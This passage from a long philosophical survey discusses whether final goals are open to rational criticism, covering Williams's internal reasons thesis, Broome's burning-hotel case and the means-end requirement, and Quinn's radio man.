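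Williams can accept this much, because he asks what would move Owen after sound deliberation, not what moves him now. Korsgaard's more serious objection is to Williams's assumption that the motivational set an agent deliberates from contains nothing that would lead every rational agent to the same conclusions. Every rational being's set might contain a capacity to respond to whatever pure reason requires. Anyone could then reach those requirements by sound deliberation from their own set, and the link between reasons and motives would not limit what reason could demand.

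Russell thinks this leaves out what Humeans most want to know, which is how pure reason could move anyone to act. Korsgaard says that rational people must be moved by their reasons, just as they must believe the conclusion of a good argument. But believing something does not set a body in motion. Russell compares her account to explaining why a flame failed to light something flammable. Finding that the material was damp explains the failure, but not how flames set things alight. He is right that Korsgaard leaves this capacity of reason unexplained, but it doesn't follow that the capacity is impossible, and Williams's argument requires that Owen lack it.

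Williams came close to conceding the point. In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, Stephen Finlay (2009) points out that Williams later said he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard here, and even counted Kant among those who believe only in internal reasons. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) presents Kant as his opponent, because Kant thought that knowing the right thing to do by reason alone gives a person a reason to do it. But if all rational agents have a faculty that would lead them to care about a consideration, that consideration is an internal reason for all of them. On this understanding, someone can accept everything Williams says about reasons and still be a Kantian. Anyone who uses his thesis against Kant has to show separately that human beings have no such faculty.

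Rachel Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, attacks an earlier step in Williams's argument, the claim that only something that motivates a person can explain what he intentionally does. She thinks the claim sounds obvious because "motivates" has two meanings. In the ordinary sense, whatever inner cause leads someone to act has motivated him. Williams needs the word to refer to an element of the motivational set that the action serves, and in that sense the claim seems false. Cohon describes a man who packs himself a lunch one evening, as he always does, although he knows he is going to a restaurant the next day. He makes the lunch on purpose, and habit explains why, but it serves nothing he wants.

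A defender of Williams may reply that the man does not make the lunch for a reason. Cohon accepts that her example does not establish that there are external reasons. That would require a clearly rational action whose cause lies outside the agent's motivational set. But Williams set out to prove that no such action is possible, and he cannot do so by assuming that every intentional action serves something in the set.

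### Coming to see things differently

In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, objects to the assumption that someone who comes to think about a matter correctly, and so gains a new motive, must have got there by deliberating correctly. As Finlay reports the objection, a person might become rational, or as McDowell prefers to say, virtuous, through conversion. Afterwards, he may see a reason that was there before, even though no argument from his earlier motives would have led him to it.

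*The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* compares conversion in McDowell's sense, which need not be religious, to the drawing that one person sees as a duck and another as a rabbit. In the same situation, one person may see that friendship demands help, while another sees an opportunity for himself. If the second person comes to see it as a friend would, he may do so without drawing any new conclusion from what he used to care about. Elijah Millgram makes the related suggestion that someone might need certain experiences before he could recognise his reasons.

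McDowell's objection exposes a gap in Williams's argument. People sometimes say that they used to be blind to something, and they may be right even if nobody could have argued them out of it. But a man who comes out of a cult's training camp may say the same, so McDowell needs a way to distinguish a convert who has come to see what matters from one who has been taken in. He can say that the first has become virtuous, and that what counts as virtue does not depend on anyone's present motives. That answer assumes there are facts about what is worth caring about, which a Humean denies.

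Williams replied that a statement about a person's reasons should be distinctively about that person. If it means only that a better person in his position would act differently, it is a general judgement about how people should be, applied to him. Finlay gives the point some support with the example of an amoralist, someone who cares nothing about morality. Telling her that she has a reason to do the right thing is supposed to put pressure on her, but telling her that she would do it if she cared about morality does not.

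Williams conceded to McDowell that it had been a mistake to make so much of the word "irrational". A believer in external reasons may think that the cruel husband has a reason to be kinder without thinking that he reasons badly. The charge of bluff does not apply to such a critic, because she never claimed that the husband could be argued into kindness. She must still explain what makes her claim about his reasons true.

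On final goals, the two positions are closer than they look. If McDowell is right, a person's final goal may be mistaken, and he may come to see this, but reasoning from his earlier outlook need not have shown it to him. His coming to see the mistake would then not be the kind of rational criticism that rational immunity rules out. Williams also weakens his own contrast between reasoning and conversion by allowing that one shades into the other, with no sharp line between them.

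### What makes a route sound

Cohon also points out that Williams has to exclude every rational process that could give Owen a new motive without starting from an old one. But Williams declines to say exactly which processes are rational, and he allows imagination to create new desires. Perhaps Owen could imagine his ancestors' lives so vividly that he came to care about their tradition, even though nothing he already cared about supported it. If Williams cannot say why this would not be deliberation, he has not shown that Owen could not reach the new motive by deliberating.

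Williams answers that people who believe in internal reasons can accept this vagueness. If it is unclear whether some train of thought counts as deliberation, it is equally unclear whether the agent has a reason, and that seems to him true to life. Those who want to call Owen irrational need a sharper standard, since they have to say what mistake he is making. Cohon agrees that this is the main task for her side. They must find a consideration that would move any well-informed, rational people, whatever their desires, and then identify the error in the reasoning of someone it does not move. She wrote in 1986 that, as far as she knew, nobody had done this.

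The word "sound" also raises the suspicion that Williams has brought in standards of his own. The man with the petrol has no reason to drink it, because Williams corrects his false belief before asking what would move him. But why correct a man's beliefs about liquids and leave his indifference to his wife as it is? Someone who thinks cruelty is a mistake about what matters will want to correct the indifference too.

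Williams answers, in a later paper that Finlay quotes, that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right. The man wants gin, so he wants to know whether the glass contains gin. Williams allows for rare exceptions, in which a person has a special interest in not knowing something. No similar argument shows that everyone who deliberates has an interest in being prudent or kind. On this account, the agent accepts the standard of soundness, and Williams has not imposed it from outside.

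This works well for plain facts. It works less well for imagination, because many people do not want to picture what their plans will do to others, and it is not obvious that this makes them worse at deliberating about how to get what they want. Williams could say that they fail to understand what they are choosing, and that understanding it is part of being correctly informed. But he would then have to say how vividly they must picture it. A man who knows in a general way that his factory is poisoning a river may change his mind only if he spends a week with the families downstream. If a sound deliberative route includes that week, Williams's theory is closer to McDowell's. If it does not, Williams needs a reason to exclude the week that does not depend on what the man would prefer to ignore.

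### What people mean by a reason

Philosophers have usually taken Williams to argue from the premise that reasons must be able to motivate. Finlay thinks the argument is surprisingly weak on this reading. If the motivational set contains only desires and similar states, Williams is assuming a Humean theory of motivation or of rationality. If it contains every disposition to be moved by anything, the claim that motives come from the set is trivial. Derek Parfit remarked that nobody who believes in external reasons would mind admitting that people who decide something must have been capable of deciding it.

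Finlay proposes that Williams was making a claim about what a reason is. In 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that when we justify an action by giving the agent's reasons, we also explain it by what the agent wanted and believed. Finlay thinks that Williams modified this view to deal with cases like the petrol. On this modified view, if the gin in a glass is a reason for a man to drink from it, then the gin explains why he would be moved to drink if he deliberated soundly. He must also be able to discover that explanation for himself.

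On this reading, when Owen asks whether he has a reason to enlist, he is asking what would move him if he thought it through without error. His evidence is his loyalties, feelings and dispositions. An external reason would have to explain why he would be moved independently of these, and nothing he could learn about himself would support believing in such an explanation. Even if believing that he had a reason would move him to enlist, that gives him no ground for the belief, because he could say the same about any reason. Finlay compares this reasoning to Baron Munchausen's claim that he lifted himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

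On this reading, Williams no longer needs to assume that every motive comes from an earlier desire. The reading also explains why Williams keeps asking what someone believes when they believe they have an external reason. But people rarely seem to deliberate by predicting what would move them, as Queloz's example of equal consideration shows. Finlay allows that such prediction is only one kind of deliberation. People may also be able to find out what would move them without thinking about their own motives at all.

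Finlay does not defend the argument he finds in Williams. He thinks its weakest point is the claim about meaning. Even if every reason is an explanation of something, it may explain why acting would be good rather than why the agent would act. A believer in external reasons can then tell Owen what is good about enlisting, if anything is, without predicting anything about him.

Julia Markovits has more recently offered a different argument for Williams's conclusion, which starts from reasons for belief. She thinks that, apart from what the senses supply, what people have reason to believe depends on what they already believe and on rules for reasoning from it. By analogy, what they have reason to do depends on what they already want. Brunero replies with the case of a doctor who prescribes a drug to which her patient is severely allergic. None of the doctor's beliefs suggests the danger, but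 only because she never looked at the chart, and it seems that she had good reason to believe the drug would do harm.

Brunero also doubts the analogy would carry over to action even if Markovits were right about belief. If the doctor had checked everything and the allergy was extremely rare, nobody would blame her for not expecting it, which is some ground for saying she had no reason to expect it. If she knew about the allergy and prescribed the drug because she did not care, people would certainly blame her, since indifference does not excuse someone in the way ignorance can. Brunero does not think any of the newer arguments he considers gives enough reason to accept Williams's conclusion.

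### How reasoning can remove a final goal

Williams states his thesis about actions, but it also bears on what people pursue for its own sake. Suppose Owen has a cousin who wants to be a soldier for its own sake, not for money or approval, and who has no false beliefs about the army. One winter he reads his grandfather's letters from the front and thinks about what it would be like to kill the people described in them. By spring he no longer wants to be a soldier. On Williams's account, this can count as deliberation, and the cousin can have lost a final goal by deliberating.

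A Humean might explain this in two ways, neither very convincing. He could say that the cousin held a false belief about war after all, so the goal was never immune to rational criticism, but the cousin may already have known every fact in the letters. Or he could say that the letters merely affected the cousin, as a drug might have done, but the cousin can say what about killing put him off. Williams does not have to choose between these explanations, because he accepts that a clearer sense of what a goal involves can properly change what someone wants.

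But the letters changed the cousin's mind only because he already felt horror at certain things and sympathy for certain people. His brother might read the same letters, imagine the same scenes just as clearly, and want to enlist as much as before. If nothing in the brother's motivational set leads away from soldiering, then on Williams's theory he has no reason to give it up. His family might call him callous, but they could not show him by reasoning that his goal was mistaken. On this theory, whether a final goal is open to rational criticism depends on the other motivations of the person who has it.

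It would be hard to know that the brother was in this position. Williams makes the same point about the sick man who will not take his medicine. We would have to be sure that he was not misinformed and that nothing he cared about could lead him to want to be well. People usually have many attachments, including some they have never noticed, and a goal that seems beyond argument now may later conflict with one of them. An agent with one final goal and no other loyalties or feelings would have no starting point for deliberating against it, unless Korsgaard is right that being rational is itself enough.

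## The man who stays in a burning hotel: can means-end reasoning be the whole of practical reason?

A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will survive only if he decides to climb out through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the sill and sings cheerfully until he burns to death. The case comes from the Oxford philosopher John Broome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it against Hume. Hume would call a desire unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief or the person chose means that would not work. The man in the hotel has no false beliefs and chooses no means, yet he seems plainly irrational.

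Instrumentalists can explain the man's mistake if they add a rule that people must take the means to their ends. But they also have to show that this rule holds without another rule about which ends to have. If it doesn't, they would have to either let reason assess ends or give up the rule about means.

A quick way to avoid the problem is to deny that the man intends to live. Some philosophers think it impossible to intend an end while knowingly refusing the only means to it. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, finds this nearly true of very simple ends. Someone who doesn't reach for the glass on his desk can hardly have the end of drinking from it now. But most ends involve many attitudes over a long time, and someone who fails to act may still show that he has the end by feeling conflict, guilt or remorse. By that test, Broome's cheerful singer is a slightly doubtful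 example of a man who intends to live. A better example would be a man who sits at the window in despair, longing to live but unable to make himself move.

### What the requirement says

Put roughly, the means-end requirement is that someone who intends an end E, and believes that M is necessary for E, must intend M. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, gives a more exact version. Rationality requires that a person intends M if, at the same moment:

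1. she intends E;
2. she believes that E will come about only if M does;
3. she believes that M will come about only if she herself now intends it.

The first condition concerns intending an end, because wanting something does not commit a person to the means. A man can coherently want a BMW and refuse the sort of job that would pay for one. The second condition concerns the person's beliefs, because nobody is incoherent for neglecting means they have never heard of.

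Broome explains the third condition with the Queen, who intends to catch a plane at ten and must be awake at six to do so. She will be awake anyway, because she means to get up at five to feed the corgis, so she can be rational without intending to be awake at six. The word "now" in the condition also matters. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz describes a smoker who wants to give up and believes that stopping all at once is the only way, but who is still working up the nerve. Raz thinks the smoker is not yet irrational, and presents this as a disagreement with Broome. But if the smoker believes he can still form the intention tomorrow, he does not meet Broome's third condition, so Broome's requirement does not apply to him. The man on the windowsill cannot put off his decision in this way.

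There are two ways to read the requirement, which differ in what the word "requires" governs:

- **Narrow scope:** if you intend E and believe that M is necessary, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary, you intend M.

On the narrow reading, the man in the hotel can do what rationality requires only by deciding to go through the window. On the wide reading, he can also comply by giving up his intention to live or his belief that the window is the only way out. If he gave up his intention to live and stayed on the sill, his attitudes would be consistent, though he might still be making a terrible mistake about the value of his life.

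The wide reading looks too lenient about the hotel, but it handles wicked ends better than the narrow one. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he ought to do whatever rationality requires, the narrow reading implies that he ought to intend the murder. On the wide reading, he can instead meet the requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power.

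Wide scope has its own difficulties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out. It treats all ways of becoming coherent alike, yet the man in the hotel would surely be less rational if he talked himself into believing that the fire would go out than if he climbed through the window. A harder case is a ruler who cannot give up either his intention or his belief, and so can be coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder. The American philosopher Michael Bratman answers that people have reason to be coherent because they have reason to govern themselves, and a ruler who cannot revise his end is not governing himself in that matter. But the ruler may not know that his end is fixed, and deciding on the murder after careful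 deliberation looks very much like self-government.

Raz thinks that the wide reading fails even when the ruler can change his mind. He holds that someone who has a reason to do one of two things has a reason to do each, because doing either would satisfy it. A reason to be coherent would therefore give the ruler some reason to kill. Broome replies with the example of a man who has a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. The man could avoid it by eating the lunch in front of him or by killing himself, and Broome finds it obvious that he has no reason at all to kill himself. Raz suspects that he may have one, but one too weak to mention. Broome seems right, because the man does not have to weigh his hunger against his life before he rejects suicide.

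They agree, though, that merely adopting something as an end does not create a reason to pursue it. Broome leaves open whether people have any reason to be coherent. He had earlier written as though they do, and says he was "simply being careless". So it may be irrational of the man to sit on the sill even if his intention to live gives him no reason to leave it. He presumably has an excellent reason to leave, since his life is worth saving, but an instrumentalist cannot appeal to that reason, because the man would have it whatever he intended.

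### Korsgaard's dilemma

Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that people are under no requirement to take the means to their ends unless there are also principles directing them to adopt certain ends. Part of her case is the charge that on Hume's view nobody could break the rule about means. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, reconstructs the rest as a dilemma:

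1. People can break the rule about means only if their ends can differ from what they actually pursue.
2. An instrumentalist might draw the distinction by saying that a person's end is what he has reason to want. But then reason assesses ends.
3. Or the instrumentalist might say that a person's end is what he "really wants", as opposed to what he thinks he wants or wants at the moment. But then people must be under a requirement to pursue what they really want, even when something else tempts them.
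4. That requirement is not itself about taking means to ends.
5. So either way the instrumentalist needs more than a rule about means.

The hotel case shows a problem with the second way of drawing the distinction. The man really wants to live, but at this moment he wants to go on singing at the window. Staying where he is is a necessary means to singing there, and he takes it. Anyone who calls him irrational must hold that his wish to live has an authority over what he does that his wish to sing lacks. Climbing out is a means to living, but that cannot establish this authority, because staying put is equally a means to singing.

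Korsgaard's own explanation is that someone who wills an end, rather than merely desiring it, commits himself to bringing it about. "To will an end is to give oneself a law," she writes. The man in the hotel has committed himself to surviving and to doing whatever that takes, so by staying he fails to keep his own commitment. On her view, people can make such a commitment only if they see the end as good in some way.

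This account explains a good deal, but Wallace (2001) objects in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* that it cannot make sense of people who act against their own judgement. A man may set out to humiliate a colleague while seeing nothing good in it. If he then refuses to take the one step that would humiliate her, he is just as incoherent as he would be if he approved of the end, though he never prescribed it to himself as good.

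Korsgaard's second explanation is that a person must take the means to her ends to be an agent at all. If timidity, idleness or depression always diverts her from her ends, then one desire after another merely moves her, and she has no will of her own. Critics answer that this gives her a reason to avoid failing constantly, but no reason to avoid failing once. The man on the windowsill may have been determined all his life, and a single fatal lapse does not show that he was never an agent.

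Korsgaard's criticism of the instrumentalist therefore seems stronger than the theory she offers instead. It is also only a conditional claim that if there are no principles about ends, there is no requirement to take the means. Korsgaard accepts the requirement and concludes that there must be principles about ends. Someone equally sure that there are no such principles can conclude that there is no such requirement. Elijah Millgram makes this point against the Kantian reading of such arguments. They may lead instead to practical nihilism, the view that there is no practical reasoning, good or bad. Those who read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason think he had already reached much the same conclusion. A nihilist has to say that the man in the hotel makes no mistake of reasoning, which is hard to believe. This makes nihilism unattractive, but it does not explain where the means-end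 requirement gets its authority.

### Hubin's groundless normativity

Hubin, who defends a Humean theory, thinks there is a position between Kant's and nihilism. He concedes that a rule nobody could break would be useless. In Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, a king who cannot bear disobedience checks an almanac for the time of sunset and orders the sun to set then. Humeans would be giving orders like the king's if they defined people's ends by their behaviour. Hubin thinks they can instead define ends as whatever a person values for its own sake.

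His example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps the peace, thinking that her mother will soften, when in fact only standing up to her would help. Because Amelia values the relationship for its own sake, she has a reason to stop keeping the peace. Her values may even give her a reason to stop caring about the relationship. If it is hopeless and she keeps spending her energy on it at the expense of everything else she values, she would do well to stop caring about it, if she can. Hubin points out that the reason would be the harm to the other things she values, not anything wrong with wanting a healthy relationship.

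Hubin suspects that Korsgaard's real worry is that instrumentalism leaves practical reason unable to endorse anything. This follows if practical reason endorses things only as means to an agent's ends, an end provides a reason for the means only if there is a reason for the end, and nothing can assess ends in themselves. Just as inheritance laws make nobody rich unless somebody owns something, passing reasons from ends to means gives nobody a reason unless there is already a reason for some end.

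Hubin denies that there must be reasons for the ends, and defends this with an analogy from legal philosophy. Legal positivists hold that law is purely a human product. A by-law is valid because a council made it under a statute, and the statute is valid because of some more basic rule. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen said that lawyers presuppose the validity of the most basic rule. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that this rule is neither valid nor invalid, because it is what settles validity within a legal system. It exists because people accept it, and asking whether it is valid makes no more sense than asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long.

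In the same way, Hubin says, a person's ultimate ends are neither advisable nor inadvisable. They are brute facts about her psychology, and an action is rationally advisable if it stands in the right relation to them. On this account, the man in the hotel ought to climb out because he values his life more than his song, even if nothing makes his life worth valuing. Hubin also doesn't need a separate principle requiring people to pursue what they really want, because he takes this to be what "rationally advisable" means.

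The reply works, but it requires what Hubin openly calls a "lowering of expectations". A person can have a legal reason to do something and rightly think it unimportant in deciding what to do, and the same is true of reasons in Hubin's sense. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them. So he can say that the man's values favour survival, but that does not amount to saying that the man should save himself. Hubin adds that people have a special relationship to a standpoint made up of their own values. This explains why advice given from that standpoint usually interests them, but it does not explain what is wrong with someone who is indifferent to such advice.

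### The Tortoise's refusal

James Dreier, another American philosopher sympathetic to Hume, gives the means-end rule a higher status. He starts from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but refuses to accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still refuses the conclusion. Achilles could add premises for ever without success, because the Tortoise will not draw inferences from the premises he already has.

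The man in the hotel could be like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts an argument's premises but will not draw its conclusion. Suppose his friends persuade him to adopt a new end, that of doing whatever rationality requires. Climbing out is a means to this end too, and he ignores it just as he did when it served his first end. Dreier concludes that nobody can give reasons to a person who does not accept the means-end rule, and infers that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

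The regress does show that the means-end rule cannot be just one more end, but it gives much weaker support to Dreier's conclusion. A person who could not draw the simplest logical inferences could not follow any argument, but that does not mean every reason for belief consists in such an inference. Likewise, even if people must be able to reason from ends to means before anyone can advise them, they may still have reasons that do not come from their ends.

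Having a reason is also different from being able to respond to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the Tortoise has reason to believe the conclusion whether or not he will draw it, perhaps simply because the evidence supports it. Similarly, the fire may be a reason for the man to leave even if he can no longer see what to do about it.

Korsgaard has used the same regress against people who believe in objective facts about what we ought to do. If a man asks why he should apply such a fact to his own actions, citing a further fact that requires him to apply it brings him no closer to acting. Her opponents reply that anyone who understands that he ought to do something already has his answer. Since a Humean and a Kantian both use the Tortoise's regress to support their views, it probably favours neither by itself.

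### Raz's doubt that the requirement is distinct

These arguments all assume that there is a special rule about means and ends whose authority needs explaining. Raz thinks the rule is a myth, which arose because philosophers treated two largely unrelated things as one.

One is the reasons people have for taking means, which Raz traces to the value of what the means make possible. He thinks that people have these instrumental reasons whatever their ends are. His example is Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old child. She has a reason to feed the child, and it would be absurd to deny that she therefore has a reason to buy food.

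The other is the failure of people who neglect the means to ends they have. Raz agrees that something has gone wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer, but does not intend to make one. But he thinks she is failing to exercise a general ability to respond to reasons as one sees them. He sees the same weakness of will in a teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well but doesn't, and in one who does care and believes this requires commenting on his students' essays, but never gets round to it. The first teacher's weakness concerns an end, and the second's a means. Chronic dithering can likewise keep a person from adopting an end or from pursuing one.

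Raz grants that some animals pursue goals without being able to deliberate about them. In people, he argues, the ability to reason about ends changes how this simpler ability works, rather than simply being added to it. Even eating and finding shelter become things that people think over and may decide against. If Raz is right, instrumentalists cannot treat reasoning about means as the safe and simple part of practical reason and reasoning about ends as a dubious addition.

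A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes Raz's view less convincing. A woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the intention. She believes she can succeed only by poisoning the office coffee, and she comes to intend that. She is now acting against her own judgement and against every good reason. Still, she seems to have met some requirement that she was breaking while she intended the murder and refused the means. If responding to reasons as she sees them were the only standard, it would be hard to say what she had put right. Raz could answer that one of her abilities as an agent has recovered while another still fails. But then there is something distinctive about fitting means to ends, even if it is only part of a larger capacity. Broome similarly complains that Raz himself recognises something like the means-end requirement, and that it seems perverse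 not to call it instrumental.

### What becomes of final goals

If Korsgaard's argument succeeds, final goals do not have rational immunity. There would be principles about what to pursue, and a person could use them to conclude that one of her final goals was mistaken. How many goals would fail depends on the principles. If willing an end required only that the agent see something good in it, a madman who thought nuclear war glorious would meet that requirement. To fault him, Korsgaard needs her further claim that anyone who wills an end is also committed to the moral law. Wallace describes this claim as extremely ambitious.

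If the argument leads to nihilism instead, no reasoning can show that a final goal is mistaken, but no reasoning can show that a decision to stay in a burning hotel is mistaken either, so final goals would have no special protection from criticism. A nihilist could not even say that someone who pursues a monstrous goal efficiently is more rational than someone who has the same goal and does nothing to achieve it.

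Hubin's account is the most stable instrumentalist position, and it preserves rational immunity, but this settles less than it seems to. On his definition a final goal cannot be rationally inadvisable in itself, much as the metre bar cannot be the wrong length. Amelia could accept this, know what her values recommend, and still wonder whether a healthy relationship with her mother is worth wanting. Hubin allows that people can evaluate goals from other standpoints, and denies only that this assesses rational advisability. Amelia could find an answer by thinking only if there is something to discover about what is worth wanting, and his theory of means and ends leaves that open.

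## The man who turns on radios: does every disposition to pursue something give a reason?

Hubin treats a person's ultimate ends as brute facts about her psychology, but many such facts give her no reason to act. The American philosopher Warren Quinn invented a case in which even a steady disposition to pursue something seems to give no reason to act.

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Quinn imagines being in a strange state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want to hear music, the news or anything else. The state is not based on anything else, such as a belief that it is good for radios to be on. Quinn cannot see how this gives him any reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so would have no downside. He writes that the state may help explain why he does it, "but it does not make the act sensible".

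Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, specify that the radio man's movements depend on what he believes and what else he wants, so they are not reflexes. He will enter a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives. Quinn is asking whether the man's disposition counts even slightly in favour of turning on radios, not whether he should spend his time this way, all things considered.

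### What the radio man lacks

The case is aimed at the functional account of desire, on which a desire is simply a state that combines with beliefs to produce behaviour. This account suits anyone attracted by Hume's claim that passions represent nothing, because a bare tendency to act makes no claim that could be false. Quinn's case suggests the following argument:

1. On the functional account, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about.
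2. The radio man is disposed in this way to turn on radios.
3. His disposition gives him no reason to turn them on.
4. So, on the functional account, a desire does not by itself give anyone a reason.
5. If desires do give reasons, they must involve something that the radio man lacks.
6. He lacks the thought that turning on radios is good, or leads to something good.
7. Such a thought can be mistaken, and reasoning may show that it is.

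The first four steps threaten the Humean theory of reasons, and the last three threaten rational immunity. Quinn concludes that a desire can justify an action only if the person thinks there is something good about what they are pursuing or something bad about what they are getting away from. On this evaluative account, a woman who collects stamps for their own sake sees something good in collecting them, and a friend might persuade her that she is wrong about that.

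A Humean who denies that there are facts about what is good will reject the last step. An example in Shaw's (2021) *Desire and What It's Rational to Do* casts doubt on the sixth step. Uma, a child, wants ice cream but is too young to think about what justifies an action. Her desire seems to support choosing ice cream just as an adult's would. Shaw uses the example to criticise the theory that desires are beliefs about reasons, but it also counts against Quinn if his "thought" requires an idea of goodness that Uma doesn't yet have.

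Quinn offers no argument for the third step, that the disposition gives the man no reason, but Smithies and Weiss try to supply one. They hold that someone has a reason only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has it. If the radio man asks himself why he is doing this, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening to the radio, doesn't enjoy turning radios on and isn't helping anybody. He cannot tell by introspection that he has the disposition, and has to infer it from his behaviour. Smithies and Weiss compare him to an imaginary person who is blind in part of his visual field but forms reliable beliefs about what is there, because he sees it unconsciously. They think this person has no reason for those beliefs until he has evidence that they are reliable.

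This argument does not apply to Hubin's view, because Smithies and Weiss discuss what it makes sense for a person to do given the information he has, whereas Hubin discusses what a well-informed adviser would recommend. People can have reasons of Hubin's kind without being able to discover them by reflection, like Williams's man whose gin is in the next glass. Still, an adviser who knew everything about the radio man would have trouble recommending a radio to him, because she could say in its favour only that he was disposed to turn it on.

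### Is it only a compulsion?

A Humean could agree that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, but argue that this is because he has a compulsion rather than a desire, and only desires give reasons. The philosopher Alex Gregory, who is not a Humean, says something similar about a heroin addict who wants to inject but believes she has no reason to. Shaw reports that Gregory considers a state that fails to respond to reasons in this way a "primitive compulsion or drive" rather than a desire.

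Shaw's counterexample is Tom, who wants a slice of cake because of its chocolate coating. A scientist alters him so that touching chocolate will hurt and cancel any pleasure, and she tells him so. Tom believes her and judges that the coating now counts against eating the cake, but he still feels inclined to eat it. It would be odd to say he has stopped wanting it. A state can therefore be a desire even if it persists against the person's judgement.

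The radio man's state also behaves much as desires do. Michael Smith (2012), in *Four Objections to the Standard Story of Action (and Four Replies)*, points out that its effects depend on whether the man has stronger opposing dispositions, such as a wish not to be shot, and on whether he believes there are radios within reach. *Detailing the Dispositional Theory of Desire* (2018), a blog post that quotes Smith, argues that this concedes Quinn's point, because a man who would leave a radio off for $1,000 but not for $10 must set some value on turning it on, and Quinn's radio man was supposed to set none. But the price may show only how strong the state is compared with his desire for money, and it does not show that he sees anything good in turning on the radio.

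The radio man would have nothing to say in favour of turning on radios even if his disposition shaped his plans, as some might say a real desire does. Suppose he saves up to visit towns with many radio shops and turns down a job in a village that has none. Few people would then call his state a mere compulsion, but his plans only give him more ways of turning on radios.

Quinn was unsure whether the state was a desire, and his conclusion does not depend on the answer. A Humean who says it isn't one must explain what it lacks. Presumably it lacks whatever enables other desires to give reasons, and that feature may be open to criticism.

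### Felt attraction

Smithies and Weiss think the man's disposition to turn on radios gives him no reason to do so because it involves no feeling. They call a desire basic if the person does not have it for any further reason, and they hold that every basic desire is a feeling of attraction or aversion, or a disposition to have one. Someone who hates tomatoes can therefore have a reason to pass them over at a salad bar while thinking about something else, because he would feel revulsion if he thought about eating them.

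They reach this view by ruling out the alternatives. A bare urge does not give a reason, since a person may feel an irresistible urge to vomit without finding vomiting at all attractive. Seeing that someone is suffering, without any feeling about it, does not by itself give a reason to help. A belief that something is good gives a reason only if the believer has grounds for it. If the radio man came to believe irrationally that turning on radios was valuable, he would still have no reason to do it. Such a belief is also unnecessary, because a hungry animal has a reason to look for food although it has no beliefs about value.

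The philosopher David Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain as other people do but has no motivation to avoid it. Smithies and Weiss consider a version in which he pursues pain while dreading it. They think he has good reason to avoid pain, and even that he desires to avoid it. His aversion doesn't move him to act, whereas the radio man is moved to act without feeling any attraction. If Smithies and Weiss are right about both men, each man's reasons match what he feels and not what he is disposed to do.

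Smithies and Weiss call basic desires "arational", meaning neither rational nor irrational, which seems to make the desires themselves immune to rational criticism. They also compare these desires to perceptions, which can mislead. A stick looks bent in water, and someone who knows about refraction has no reason to believe that it is bent, though she is not irrational to see it that way. Smithies and Weiss say that feeling attracted to something gives a person a reason to believe that it has some value. If that is how attraction supports action, a person who learned that the thing was worthless would presumably lose her reason to pursue it, even if she still felt attracted.

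They resist something close to this conclusion in discussing a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They think the yen gives him a reason to drink it, which the prospect of being sick outweighs. That may be right, but they would then have to explain why the yen still gives him a reason once he knows that there is nothing good about drinking paint.

### The saucer of mud

Hubin's *Irrational Desires* (1991) defends the more permissive view that any basic desire gives a reason, as long as it is logically possible to satisfy it. Hubin discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone, whom he names Scarlet, who wants a saucer of mud for no further purpose. Richard Norman called such a desire unintelligible and concluded that it gives no reason. Hubin asks what "unintelligible" could mean here.

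It may be unclear whether Scarlet wants to own the mud or to hold it, but she can settle that without explaining what she wants it for. Other people may find it hard to sympathise with her unless the mud reminds her of, say, her family's land, but Hubin thinks that this concerns their understanding of her and has no bearing on her reasons. Finally, she can give no further reason for wanting the mud, but Hume's man can give none for hating pain either. The desire to avoid pain is easier to explain because almost everyone shares the psychology behind it, but this explanation does not justify the desire.

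This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a goal merely because it is strange. But it does not answer Quinn, because readers naturally imagine that Scarlet would be pleased to get her mud and sorry to lose it, whereas the radio man does not care about radios at all. If Scarlet merely tended to pick up saucers of mud, without caring whether she had one, it would be much less obvious that she had a reason to.

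Hubin could say that the radio man has a reason too weak for anyone to notice. In *Desires, Whims and Values*, he says something similar about people who feel a sudden whim to step off a cliff. The whim may give them a reason, but their other reasons far outweigh it. He compares this to a speedboat whose passengers cannot tell from the ride whether a weak second propeller is pushing the other way. But Quinn's man can turn on some of his radios without giving anything up, so he need not have stronger opposing reasons that would hide a weak one.

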